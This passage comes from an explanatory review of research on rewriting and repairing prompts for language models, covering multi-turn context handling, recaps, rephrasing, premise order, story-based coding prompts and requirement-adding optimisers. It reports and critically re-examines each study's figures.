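*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* calls a turn self-contained if the user's messages include all the information needed to answer it, as Jay's do. It calls a turn referential if the answer depends on something that appears only in an earlier reply. Dropping the solver's replies works only for self-contained turns.

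The researchers took real technical conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and had GPT-5-mini judge whether the model responded better with or without its earlier replies. Omitting them helped when the user asked something new or commented on the previous reply, but hurt when the user simply carried on. In one conversation, a user reported "still getting" the same error after following the model's advice. Without its earlier replies, the model recommended steps that the user had already tried.

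When GPT-5-mini was both solver and judge, it preferred Gated Reset to omission in 86.1% of comparisons and to the untouched conversation in 83.8%. It is unclear whether people would agree. A DeepSeek judge agreed with GPT-5-mini on 87.5% of a sample of comparisons, but in another check, three other judges preferred omission to Reset where GPT-5-mini had preferred Reset on the same replies. When GPT-5 was both solver and judge, neither Reset nor Rewrite beat the alternatives. On a different benchmark, in which a simulated user and the solver work out the task together, the results were mixed and most differences depended on a few problems.

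The limit is clearest in tool use. In a simulated telecoms help desk, an agent runs checks on a customer's phone and account, and the results appear only on the assistant's side of the conversation. The table gives the average success rate over three runs of 19 tasks.

| Repair | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 70.2% | 78.9% |
| Assistant omission | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
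| AC3 Gated Reset | 57.9% | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| AC3 Rewrite | 47.4% | 57.9% | 66.7% |
| AC3 Augment | 47.4% | 50.9% | 57.9% |

With omission, the agent lost the result of every check, so it repeated the checks until it ran out of steps. The 0% therefore reflects the loss of both the tool results and the model's own reasoning. A method that removed only the reasoning might do better.

No version of AC3 beat leaving the conversation unchanged. Gated Reset scored 7 to 12 points lower, which could be due to chance in a test this small. Augment did significantly worse with all three models even though it removes nothing, so the added analysis seems to have hurt performance. A software fault that inserted badly formatted analyses does not appear to explain this, since fixing it changed one result by only 2.3 points. There may also have been little for AC3 to repair. When one of the researchers read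 11 failed GPT-5-mini conversations, only one seemed to have failed because the agent was stuck on its earlier replies.

### Consolidation and document search

Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, so a restated request also serves as the search query. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* tested recap and snowball with three models and seven search methods, on questions that require facts from several documents. In the main comparison, the search used only the latest message. With recap, that message restates the full request.

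With three of the search methods, recap recovered 92–123% of the loss and snowball recovered 94–117%. With the other four, recap recovered only 7–39%. Snowball recovered 38–49% with three of those four, but did worse than no repair with BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query.

The three successful methods first use a language model to pick out names or keywords from the query. The others compare the query's text with the documents more directly, so chatty phrases such as "I'm trying to find out" can make their results worse. BM25 found 45.6% of the relevant passages when given the original question, but only 18.6% when given all the pieces in one message. HippoRAG, one of the successful methods, found 61.7% with the original question and 65.1% with the combined pieces. A restatement that is clear to the solver can therefore still be a poor search query.

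Recoveries of around 100% are much higher than the 44–52% that Laban and colleagues found for recap, but the loss to recover was also much smaller. Splitting a question across messages lowered scores by an average of only 7.1 points on a 100-point measure of how closely the answer's wording matches that of the correct answer. The measure also uses the best answer in each conversation, so recap benefits from an extra attempt.

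### Recaps in long coding conversations

Recaps help less when each message asks for a change to existing work. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models 542 short Python tasks, each followed by seven requests for changes. The requests included checking for invalid inputs, accepting numbers written as text, storing results for reuse and turning the function into a class. After every message, the researchers reran the original task's tests to check that the code still did what it had at the start.

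They tried a snowball-style recap, which listed all the earlier changes before each new request. They also tried a check that ran the tests after each change. If more tests failed than before, the model received its last working version and one chance to make the change again. The table shows the average share of tests passed.

| Model and repair | First message | Last message | Change in points |
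|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, none | 87.6% | 75.8% | −11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, recap | 91.2% | 80.1% | −11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, test check | 91.1% | 87.9% | −3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, both | 90.5% | 87.0% | −3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 76.1% | 31.6% | −44.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recap | 76.1% | 35.8% | −40.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, test check | 76.1% | 47.3% | −28.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 76.1% | 42.3% | −33.8 |

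With recaps, DeepSeek-V3 finished 4.3 points higher, but it had also started 3.6 points higher. Recaps begin only with the second message, so they could not have caused the higher starting score. The model's decline was almost the same with and without recaps, although the share of tasks that got worse fell from 43.2% to 36.7%. Llama-3.1-8B started from the same score with and without recaps, and gained 4.2 points with them.

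The test check helped far more, and adding recaps to it brought no further benefit. The check had an advantage in this comparison because it uses the same tests that produce the final score. Ma and colleagues' review of 384 failures suggests why recaps do so little. Only 21.1% involved a forgotten or half-remembered requirement. In 55.7%, new code conflicted with earlier requirements, most often because new input validation rejected inputs that the original task allowed. A recap can remind the model that those inputs must still work, but the model also has to write code that accepts them.

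## Rewriting a single prompt without adding requirements

A prompt given all at once can also be badly organised, and a rewriter can reword or rearrange it before the solver reads it. Earlier results suggest that this helps little. Models kept 95.1% of their performance when a bulleted list replaced the original instruction, and casual wording made no significant difference to the coding agents in *RealSWE*. Several rewriting methods have still produced large gains, but their rewrites often give the solver more than a clearer statement of the task, so it is hard to tell what helped.

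### Rephrase and Respond

In *Rephrase and Respond*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had models reword a question before answering it. In the one-step form, the model follows a single instruction to rephrase and expand the question, then respond. In the two-step form, a rewriter rewords the question, and a solver, which may be a weaker model, receives both versions. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy with the one-step form.

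| Task | Original question | Rephrase and Respond |
|---|---|---|
| Was this person born on an even day? | 54.3% | 93.3% |
| In an even month? | 58.1% | 84.0% |
| In an even year? | 57.1% | 89.5% |
| Which of two people was born first? | 98.4% | 100% |
| Common-sense questions | 84.1% | 85.5% |
| Working out a date | 69.9% | 75.9% |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 79.6% | 84.5% |
| Joining the last letters of two words | 52.1% | 99.1% |
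| Joining the last letters of four words | 21.4% | 86.8% |
| Is the coin still heads up? | 74.6% | 99.1% |
| Average | 65.0% | 89.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the even-number, last-letter and coin tasks, which gained 39 points on average. The other four gained 3.5.

Ambiguity explains some of this. GPT-4 sometimes took "even month" to mean a month with an even number of days. Spelling out the usual meaning removes the confusion, but it also fills a small gap in the prompt by adding a definition the user did not write.

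The last-letter tasks are not obviously ambiguous, so the one-step form may help there mainly because GPT-4 writes something before it answers, as it would if prompted to think step by step. Deng and colleagues compared the two instructions on two further tasks, which they present as cases where step-by-step prompting falls short. In one, GPT-4 had to guess the first character of a Chinese idiom. It got 34 of 105 right from the plain question, 33 with step-by-step reasoning and 37 after rephrasing. These results do not show how much step-by-step reasoning would have helped on the original ten tasks.

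The two-step form is a better test of the wording itself, because the solver does not write the new version. On five tasks, the small model Vicuna-13B scored 3.6 to 5.0 points higher with GPT-4's rewordings than with its own.

### Repeating the prompt word for word

A language model reads from left to right and can use only earlier tokens when it processes each new one. If a prompt lists the answer options before the question, the model processes the options without access to the question. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tried to fix this by including the whole prompt twice. When the model processes the second copy, it can relate every part of the request to every other part, even though the repetition adds no new information.

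Repeating the prompt significantly raised accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and significantly lowered it in none. The tests covered seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answering without step-by-step reasoning. On a task of finding the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.3% to 97.3%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help.

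Most of the benefit of repetition disappeared when the prompt told the models to think step by step. Repetition then helped in 5 of 28 tests and hurt in one, while chance alone would produce one or two improvements at the significance threshold used (p < 0.1). Leviathan and colleagues note that reasoning models often restate parts of the request without being asked. A separate rephrasing step therefore probably helps current reasoning models much less than it helped GPT-4 in 2023, although the evidence is indirect because these tests repeated prompts rather than rephrasing them.

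Repetition also makes the evidence for other methods harder to interpret. The two-step form of Rephrase and Respond gives the solver both the original prompt and the rewritten one, so the task appears twice even if the rewrite is poor.

### The order of the conditions

A rewriter can also keep the sentences and change only their order. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect with logic puzzles made of nonsense words. Each puzzle contains facts such as "Alice is kone" and rules such as "If fum, then wozz". The model has to prove a conclusion, and only a completely valid proof counts.

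The researchers put the same rules in five different orders. They described each order by

τ = (S − R) / (S + R)

where S is the number of pairs of rules that appear in the same order as in the proof, and R is the number that appear in the reverse order. The proof's own order has τ = 1, its exact reverse has τ = −1, and an unrelated order has a τ of about 0. The table shows the share of correct proofs for puzzles that need 12 rules.

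| Model | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Every model did best when the rules were listed in the order the proof uses them. Models tended to use the rules in the order they appeared, and when the next rule did not apply yet, they often invented the fact it required.

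A rewriter would struggle to use this effect, because it has to find the proof before it can put the rules in proof order. That order also shows the solver which rule to use next, so part of the advantage comes from a hint about the solution.

Chen and colleagues also reordered 220 school maths problems. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it into $5 bills. He ends up with

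(50 − 10) / 2 × 3 × 4 = 240 bills

All four models solved the original problem but failed when the story mentioned the lost bills only at the end. One response subtracted them last and gave 290. Over the whole set, accuracy fell by 6.9 to 15.5 points, with GPT-4-turbo dropping from 94.1% to 85.0%. These losses probably overstate the effect of a typical reordering, because the researchers found candidates by having a program try different orders until a model failed.

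Later studies found smaller effects. In *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025), LLaMA models generally did 2–3% better when conditions came in sequence than when they were shuffled. Training LLaMA3-8B on shuffled conditions raised its scores by 7 to 8 points on both sequential and shuffled conditions, but did not narrow the gap.

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described lines of up to 1,024 people to models using statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then asked about the two people at the ends. Reshuffling the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. But the statements were already in random order, so the experiment did not test whether a helpful order would improve accuracy.

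Changing the wording had a larger effect. Turning "Amy is in front of Bob" into "Bob is behind Amy" throughout lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9.1 points and GPT-5's, at its minimal reasoning setting, by another 11.2. A rewriter can therefore lower accuracy even when it preserves the meaning exactly.

Reasoning removed most of this sensitivity. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 77.1% on the original statements and 82.6% on versions that were both reworded and reshuffled. With high reasoning effort, it scored 99.9% and 99.4%. But in a separate test with 2,048 people, the high-effort scores were 94.0% and 65.0%. That test also presented the statements differently, so length may not be the only cause of the lower scores.

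Accurate models seem to keep track of order internally. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports that, across 16 models, those that solved reordered problems more accurately also represented the different orders more distinctly.

### A trained rewriter with a filter

Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rewrite Prompts for Bootstrapping LLMs on Downstream Tasks*, trained a small model to rewrite the text a larger model has to process. Their main example is German-to-English translation. To create training data, they had a language model translate the English reference texts back into German. They then trained the rewriter to turn the original German into this machine-written German, which should suit the larger model better.

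The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches the reference on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Type of text | No rewriting | mBART rewriter (406M parameters) | mT5 rewriter (220M) | Tiny mBART rewriter (60M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 27.75 | 28.06 | 26.90 | 26.23 |
| Medicine | 31.67 | 34.57 | 32.25 | 29.36 |
| Law | 24.21 | 26.94 | 26.83 | 23.32 |
| Koran | 12.37 | 12.51 | 11.90 | 11.20 |

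The largest rewriter improved results on all four types of text, although two of the gains were tiny. The smallest rewriter worsened every translation score.

A filter compares each rewrite with the original and restores the original if the two differ too much. One of its measures is the edit rate,

edit rate = number of word changes / number of words in the original

The edit rate can reveal that a rewriter has started to ramble, but not that it has made a small mistake in an important condition. Changing "2 melt every 15 minutes" to "2 melt every 50 minutes" alters one word in five, and a much smaller share of Jay's whole problem. Putting the sentences in a better order could preserve the meaning and still produce a high edit rate.

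Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Average accuracy rose by about one point or less. The rewriting instructions for the sentiment task were to make positive sentences more positive and negative ones more negative. Following them requires having the correct label already, so the result is hard to apply to new sentences. Zhou and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for reasoning and planning tasks.

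### How StoryCoder works

*StoryCoder* makes much larger changes to the prompt. It turns a programming problem into a story in three steps.

1. The rewriter chooses one of eight categories of algorithm, such as sorting and searching, and picks a genre to suit it.
2. It rewrites the problem as a task overview, a set of constraints and worked examples, all within the story. The instructions tell it to keep every goal, limit and example.
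3. The solver writes a program from the story, either by itself or together with the original problem.

In one problem, a robot crosses a grid, collecting coins and losing some to robbers, at most two of which it can neutralise. In the story version, "Pathfinder Unit 7" crosses a ruined city full of crystals and scavenger bots, and can use its "Disruptor Field" twice. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote faulty programs from both the original problem and a paraphrase, but a correct one from the story.

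Jang and colleagues tested 11 models on 105 HumanEval tasks, 175 LiveCodeBench problems and 265 harder problems from the competition site Codeforces. For each problem, the rewriter produced five stories. The solver wrote one program from each story alone and one from each story with the original prompt attached, for a total of ten. The baseline was ten programs from the original prompt.

The three closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote their own stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the stories for the eight open models. The table gives the average pass@10.

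| Models and benchmark | Original | StoryCoder | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, HumanEval | 92.70% | 94.92% | 2.22 | 2.4% |
| Closed, LiveCodeBench | 45.71% | 50.67% | 4.96 | 10.9% |
| Closed, Codeforces | 48.68% | 56.36% | 7.68 | 15.8% |
| Open, HumanEval | 81.31% | 89.76% | 8.45 | 10.4% |
| Open, LiveCodeBench | 26.36% | 32.22% | 5.86 | 22.2% |
| Open, Codeforces | 18.96% | 28.58% | 9.62 | 50.7% |

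The paper's headline figure is an average gain of 18.7%, which matches the mean of the six relative gains. The mean absolute gain is 6.5 points. The open models' gains on Codeforces raise the relative average a lot because their starting score was low.

### Mixed stories and unsuitable genres

Jang and colleagues argue that a story helps by joining scattered conditions into a coherent whole. To test this, they combined the overview, constraints and examples from three different stories about the same problem. The mixed versions produced better results than the original prompt but worse results than complete stories.

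This result shows that consistency within a story matters. An overview about a robot and crystals may not fit constraints about a knight and gold, so mixing the two stories fragments the prompt in a new way. The result doesn't show that the original prompt was too fragmented, because the researchers didn't vary how scattered its conditions were.

In another test, the rewriter had to use one of 20 unsuitable genres, including tax returns, obituaries and gravestone inscriptions. These stories led to worse results than stories in a genre the rewriter chose. The researchers conclude that a suitable genre helps the solver reason. But a programming problem is also harder to fit into a gravestone inscription, so the rewriter may have explained the task less clearly. Both tests used only Gemini 2.5 Flash.

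The results for longer problems are mixed. If stories help by connecting scattered conditions, they should help more with long descriptions. On 128 long Codeforces problems, Gemini rose from 35.9% to 53.9%, more than twice its gain on the shorter ones. The open models rose from 6.7% to 12.3% on average, a smaller gain in percentage points than on the shorter problems.

### Does the story give away the algorithm?

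The rewriter is instructed to introduce the chosen algorithm in the overview, "with its logic explained as part of the setting or scenario". The Pathfinder story describes its task as "a classic dynamic programming puzzle", naming a standard technique that builds a solution from smaller subproblems. This hints at the solution without adding a requirement. Solvers seem to follow such hints, since their correct programs more often used the rewriter's chosen algorithm when they were given stories.

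The hint seems to explain only part of the gain. When Jang and colleagues removed the algorithm and genre from the instructions, the open models kept about 74% of their gain on LiveCodeBench and 95% on Codeforces. On HumanEval they did better without the hint. A strong rewriter could still suggest a method without being told to. In the Pathfinder example, though, the faulty program from the original prompt had already used dynamic programming, so the hint can't explain the difference there.

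### Does pass@10 reward variety?

The solvers also wrote code at a temperature of 0.2, which makes repeated answers to the same prompt very similar. The baseline's ten programs are therefore similar attempts at one prompt, while StoryCoder's ten programs come from ten different prompts.

In the earlier pass@k example, ten independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of being correct, had an 89% chance of including a correct program. Ten identical programs would have only a 20% chance. Varied wordings can therefore raise pass@10 even if a typical program is no more likely to be correct. The effect is smaller in practice because the wordings do not succeed independently.

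The appendix shows signs of this effect. With about one to four attempts, stories do not consistently beat the original prompt, but their advantage on the two harder benchmarks grows as the number of attempts rises. The next table compares the gains in points for each type of prompt with those from pooling the two.

| Prompts | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed models** | | | |
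| Five stories | +0.7 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Five stories with the original attached | +2.6 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| All ten | +2.2 | +5.0 | +7.7 |
| **Open models** | | | |
| Five stories | +2.9 | +2.9 | +5.8 |
| Five stories with the original attached | +7.0 | +4.7 | +6.2 |
| All ten | +8.5 | +5.9 | +9.6 |

Pooling produced much of the closed models' gain on the two harder benchmarks, most clearly for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On Codeforces, its pass@5 fell from 44.6% with the original prompt to 32.5% with stories alone, but pooling both types of prompt gave it a pass@10 of 51.0%, compared with 47.2% for the baseline.

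Ordinary paraphrases helped much less. They raised the open models' average pass@10 by 2.5 points on HumanEval, 0.9 on LiveCodeBench and 1.2 on Codeforces, and lowered Gemini's Codeforces score from 60.0% to 50.5%. Jang and colleagues take this as evidence that new wording alone isn't enough. However, paraphrases also vary less than stories do, which may explain part of the difference. An earlier storytelling method designed for multiple-choice questions achieved 60–86% of StoryCoder's gains with the open models, which suggests that StoryCoder's programming-specific format is not essential.

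Stories also made a single attempt by Gemini 2.5 Flash more likely to succeed, so variety does not explain all of their benefit. Jang and colleagues sorted the model's programs into correct ones, faulty implementations of the right algorithm, and programs with the wrong algorithm. Stories increased the share of correct programs and reduced both kinds of error.

### How much depends on the rewriter?

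The open models' main reported gains came from stories they did not write, because many of them couldn't write usable ones reliably. Only 36.7% of the stories from Llama-3.1-8B were usable, compared with 96.0% from Gemma 2 27B. The table shows the open models' average scores with stories from different rewriters. Its Codeforces baseline is slightly lower than the one in the main results.

| Rewriter | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
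|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.31% | 26.36% | 18.01% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.76% | 32.22% | 27.41% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.45% | 28.64% | 21.71% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.86% | 28.86% | 22.61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.75% | 28.86% | 22.76% |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 89.22% | 29.35% | 23.50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 90.67% | 26.05% | 22.30% |

With Qwen's stories, the LiveCodeBench average did not rise. But the comparison is uneven, because the story scores appear to count only problems with enough usable stories, about two-thirds of the set for Qwen, while the baseline covers every problem. The two sets of problems may differ in difficulty.

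Gemma's stories allow a fairer comparison, because they cover at least 95% of each benchmark. Their gain was 76% as large as the gain from Gemini's stories on HumanEval, but only about 43% as large on LiveCodeBench and 51% on Codeforces. When Gemma 2 27B solved problems from its own stories, its score rose from 76.2% to 84.0% on HumanEval, from 22.4% to 27.1% on Codeforces, and from 27.4% to 28.6% on LiveCodeBench, which is two more problems out of 175.

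Gains were also small for newer models. Jang and colleagues tested three of them on stories with the original problem attached and measured pass@5 on LiveCodeBench. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 61.1% to 61.7%, GPT-5.4-mini from 51.4% to 53.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 65.1% to 66.9%. Together, the models solved eight more problems out of 525. More varied prompts or stating the task twice could account for a difference of that size.

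### Stories with a single attempt

*Chain-of-Code Collapse* (Roh, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), also known as *Break-The-Chain*, tested stories with only one program per problem. Llama-3.1-8B rewrote 100 LiveCodeBench problems, with instructions to turn each introduction into a story and leave the constraints and examples unchanged. Nine models then attempted the rewritten problems.

The study reports that stories helped eight of the nine models, but its breakdown by difficulty contradicts this. The scores on the original problems imply that 33 problems were easy, 50 medium and 17 hard. The last column below shows the overall score recalculated from the breakdown using these counts.

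| Model | Original | Story, overall score as reported | Story, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 97.4% | 94% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90% | 63.4% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-14B | 88% | 91.2% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83% | 90.4% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 71% | 83.0% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 59% | 79.7% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 54% | 70.5% | 48% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 57.7% | 34% |
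| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 44.7% | 22% |

In the recalculated figures, stories lowered the scores of seven models and raised those of two, by 2 and 3 points. These figures are more believable because a model that writes one program for each of 100 problems can only score a whole-number percentage. The reported overall scores may measure something else, such as the share of tests that each program passed.

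Claude 3.7 Sonnet's collapse is harder to explain. Roh and colleagues suggest that the model relied on surface patterns in the original wording. They also noticed that it wrote fewer code comments after a similar rewrite that turned the problems into games. But the model did much worse with every type of rewrite, even on easy problems, so a fault in the test setup is also possible.

The recalculated scores fit StoryCoder's results, which show no consistent gain when the solver has only a few attempts. They are weaker evidence of what a better rewriter could achieve, because Llama-3.1-8B also wrote few usable stories in Jang and colleagues' experiments.

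## Adding missing requirements to the prompt

A developer can repair an incomplete prompt by adding the missing requirements, but adding every requirement that might matter produces a long list, and models follow each item on a long list less reliably. Several methods therefore automate the choice of what to add and how to word it. Some raise scores a great deal, but only by using information that many prompts lack, such as a set of tests or a finished solution.

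### The cost of stating everything

Besides the ten-requirement prompts described earlier, Yang and colleagues tested prompts that stated 1, 5 or 19 of a task's 20 requirements. When a prompt stated only one requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. In health advice and lesson planning, the average fell from 95.0% to 78.5%.

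About 37.5% of the requirements lost more than 5 points, and a few nearly disappeared from the answers. GPT-4o's use of analogies and examples in code explanations fell by 81.3 points.

In 11.4% of pairs of requirements, stating one lowered compliance with the other by more than 5 points. The conflict between beginner-friendly code explanations and technical detail caused drops of up to 41.1 points. The code explanation task also has a 500-word limit, which leaves fewer than 30 words for each of the other requirements.

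Adding instructions can cause mistakes even when the instructions don't conflict. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini rules that could not conflict, each telling it to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model made more mistakes as the number of rules grew, and its share of correct replacements fell below 95% after about 37 or 38 rules. With more natural instructions, accuracy can drop much sooner. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro followed a rule about the number of characters per line 99% of the time on its own, but 20% of the time alongside five other instructions.

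Newer models also have a limit. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 simple rules about matters such as word counts and forbidden words. At 80 rules, no model produced a single answer that obeyed all of them, whatever the layout of the list. This is a strict standard. A model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would produce a perfect answer with probability

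0.95⁸⁰ = 1.7%

so the models may still have followed most of the rules.

Yang and colleagues call listing every requirement an "anti-pattern". That label seems too strong for requirements that models usually miss, because leaving a requirement out lowered compliance more, on average, than putting it in a long list. The stronger objection to a long list is that much of it is unnecessary, since models meet many requirements without being told.

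### Optimisers that check each requirement

A prompt optimiser is a program that rewrites a prompt to improve a model's answers, often by trying several versions. Yang and colleagues first tried two existing optimisers on 60 prompts, each with 19 requirements, with Llama-3.3-70B answering the prompts. OpenAI's optimiser rewrites the prompt without seeing any answers. The other, COPRO, tests each new version by having a language model rate the answers from 1 to 10 for how well they follow the prompt.

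They then built two optimisers that use the validators from their earlier experiments to check an answer against each requirement separately. The first, COPRO-R, changes how the prompt states the requirements.

1. It proposes a new version of the prompt.
2. The solver answers 30 training examples with that version.
3. The validators check every answer against all 20 requirements, including any that the prompt leaves out.
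4. COPRO-R uses the average score to propose another version, up to a total of nine.

The resulting prompts put the requirements in a more logical order, merged related ones and sometimes dropped a few.

The second optimiser, called Bayesian, changes which requirements appear but not the wording. Each of the 19 requirements can be included or left out, which gives 2¹⁹ = 524,288 combinations, far too many to test. The optimiser therefore tries a few, estimates which choices tend to go with high scores, and uses those estimates to choose the next combination. It receives the same average score as COPRO-R.

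The table shows the share of requirements met, with the average length of the prompt in tokens.

| Optimiser | Code explanation | Travel advice | Product descriptions | Average | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% | 79.7% | 315 |
| OpenAI | 77.4% | 79.8% | 84.5% | 80.6% | 887 |
| COPRO | 80.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% | 81.9% | 264 |
| COPRO-R | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% | 85.5% | 279 |
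| Bayesian | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% | 83.5% | 168 |

Yang and colleagues report an average gain of 4.8%, the mean of 5.8 points for COPRO-R and 3.8 for the Bayesian optimiser. The 43% reduction in prompt length they report applies only to the Bayesian optimiser. It dropped about half of the requirements, most often those about format, which models tend to meet anyway. Neither optimiser improved results much for travel advice, and most of the Bayesian optimiser's gain came from product descriptions.

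Yang and colleagues blame the weak results of the ordinary optimisers on the feedback these optimisers receive. A rating of 6 out of 10 does not show that the answer omitted the visa reminder. OpenAI's optimiser receives no feedback, and it nearly tripled the length of prompts that were already hard to follow.

But the ordinary optimisers also used less computing. Checking 20 requirements separately takes more computing than asking for one rating, so nine rounds of COPRO-R use as much as 60 rounds of COPRO. When Yang and colleagues gave COPRO those 60 rounds on the code task, it finished only 0.2 points behind COPRO-R, although it took 2.8 times as long. Detailed feedback may therefore mainly make the search faster.

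Results were also mixed on a prompt for building websites, written by users of the coding tool Cursor. COPRO-R raised compliance with the 25 requirements from 44.1% to 53.5%. The Bayesian optimiser reached 47.4%, less than OpenAI's 50.4%, but cut the prompt from 431 tokens to 121.

Both new optimisers maximise an average, which can hide the omissions that matter most. A warning about dangerous activities counts no more than a rule about special characters. Conditional requirements also have little effect on the average. If a fifth of the 30 training examples involved foreign travel, only six would show whether the visa reminder was worth stating. Because the Bayesian optimiser deliberately relies on a model's usual behaviour, a developer has to check its choices again whenever the model changes.

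The experiment provides little evidence about finding forgotten requirements. The prompts already stated 19 of the 20, and the researchers had written a validator for the other one. A requirement that nobody had thought of would have no validator, so nothing would lead either optimiser to add it.

### Optimising prompts that lack essential facts

Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, tested optimisers on questions with much larger gaps. They used four sets of questions:

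- multiple-choice maths questions without their context, but with the four options
- school maths problems reduced to the final question
- medical questions without important details about the patient
- the incomplete Python tasks that Larbi and colleagues had written.

In the second set, Jay's problem would be reduced to finding how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight.

They tried two widely used optimisers. MIPROv2 generates candidate instructions and sets of solved examples, then searches for the best combination. GEPA keeps a group of candidate instructions and uses a language model to revise them based on scores and error messages. Both produce one set of instructions for a whole type of task, so neither can supply facts about a particular question.

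The table gives the results with GPT-4.1-mini as the solver. The last three rows use rewrites based on a reference answer, or the full description.

| What the solver received | Multiple-choice maths | School maths | Medicine | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete question | 24.8% | 1.1% | 87.7% | 33.9% |
| With MIPROv2 | 45.5% | 4.2% | 86.4% | 37.8% |
| With GEPA | 42.6% | 1.2% | 87.9% | 34.1% |
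| Rewrite, no guideline | 54.6% | 8.9% | 74.9% | 49.7% |
| Rewrite, AGOPS guideline | 89.1% | 90.6% | 90.4% | 87.6% |
| Full description | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.6% | 77.0% |

Most of the gap remained after optimisation. On school maths, the optimisers could do little to close it, because a general instruction cannot supply a fact missing from a particular problem, such as how many snowballs Jay makes. They did better on multiple-choice maths, where the solver can use the options as clues or guess.

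Optimisation also made the solver less likely to abstain when information was missing. On school maths, it abstained from 94.6% of the original questions but only 15.8% of those with GEPA's instructions. Accuracy barely changed, so the share of wrong answers rose from about 4% to 83%. The optimisers targeted correct answers and gave no credit for sensible refusals.

On the Python tasks, GEPA produced instructions for the solver to guess the conventions of coding datasets and to accept arguments that were not in the description. This avoids some crashes, but the solver still has no information about what those arguments are for.

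### How AGOPS writes its guidelines

Richter and colleagues' own method, AGOPS, optimises advice for the person or model writing the prompt. For example, its guideline for Python tasks includes advice to state the order of a function's arguments, what the function returns and whether it alters its input. AGOPS develops each guideline in four steps.

1. A rewriter receives an incomplete question, its reference answer and a draft guideline, and writes a new prompt.
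2. The solver answers the new prompt without seeing the original question or the reference answer.
3. A program scores the solver's answer and returns comments, such as error messages.
4. GEPA revises the guideline, and the process repeats with other questions.

Rewriting prompts with the guidelines raised scores on all four datasets compared with rewriting without them, including by 81.7 points on school maths. Qwen3 32B showed the same pattern, reaching 86.6% on school maths and 74.9% on Python.

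In these tests, however, the rewriter had the missing information because its input included the reference answers to the test questions as well as the training questions. For the maths and medical questions, each answer came with a worked explanation, and for the Python tasks it was a correct program. The worked solution to Jay's snowball problem would mention the 20 snowballs an hour, the melting and the target of 60, so the rewriter would only have to copy them into the problem.

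Richter and colleagues use the reference answer to stand in for a user who knows the facts but doesn't realise that they matter. They call the results an upper bound, since real users do not know the answer and may not follow the guideline precisely. They did not test the guidelines with real users. Reading one might well remind a user to mention an allergy, but the 90.6% does not measure how often that would happen.

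The comparison with no guideline also makes the method look better than it is. The rewriter's standing instructions tell it not to fill in missing details from the reference answer unless explicitly asked, so without a guideline it had the facts but little permission to use them. Some of the 81.7 points must therefore come from lifting this restriction, and the experiment does not show how many.

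### Checking that the prompt does not give away the answer

A rewriter that has seen the answer could simply put it in the prompt. To discourage this during optimisation, AGOPS measures how much of the reference answer appears in each new prompt:

λ = |(P ∩ A) − Q| / |A − Q|

P, A and Q are the sets of six-character sequences in the new prompt, the reference answer and the original question, respectively. The formula gives the share of the answer's text that appears in the new prompt, ignoring anything already in the question.

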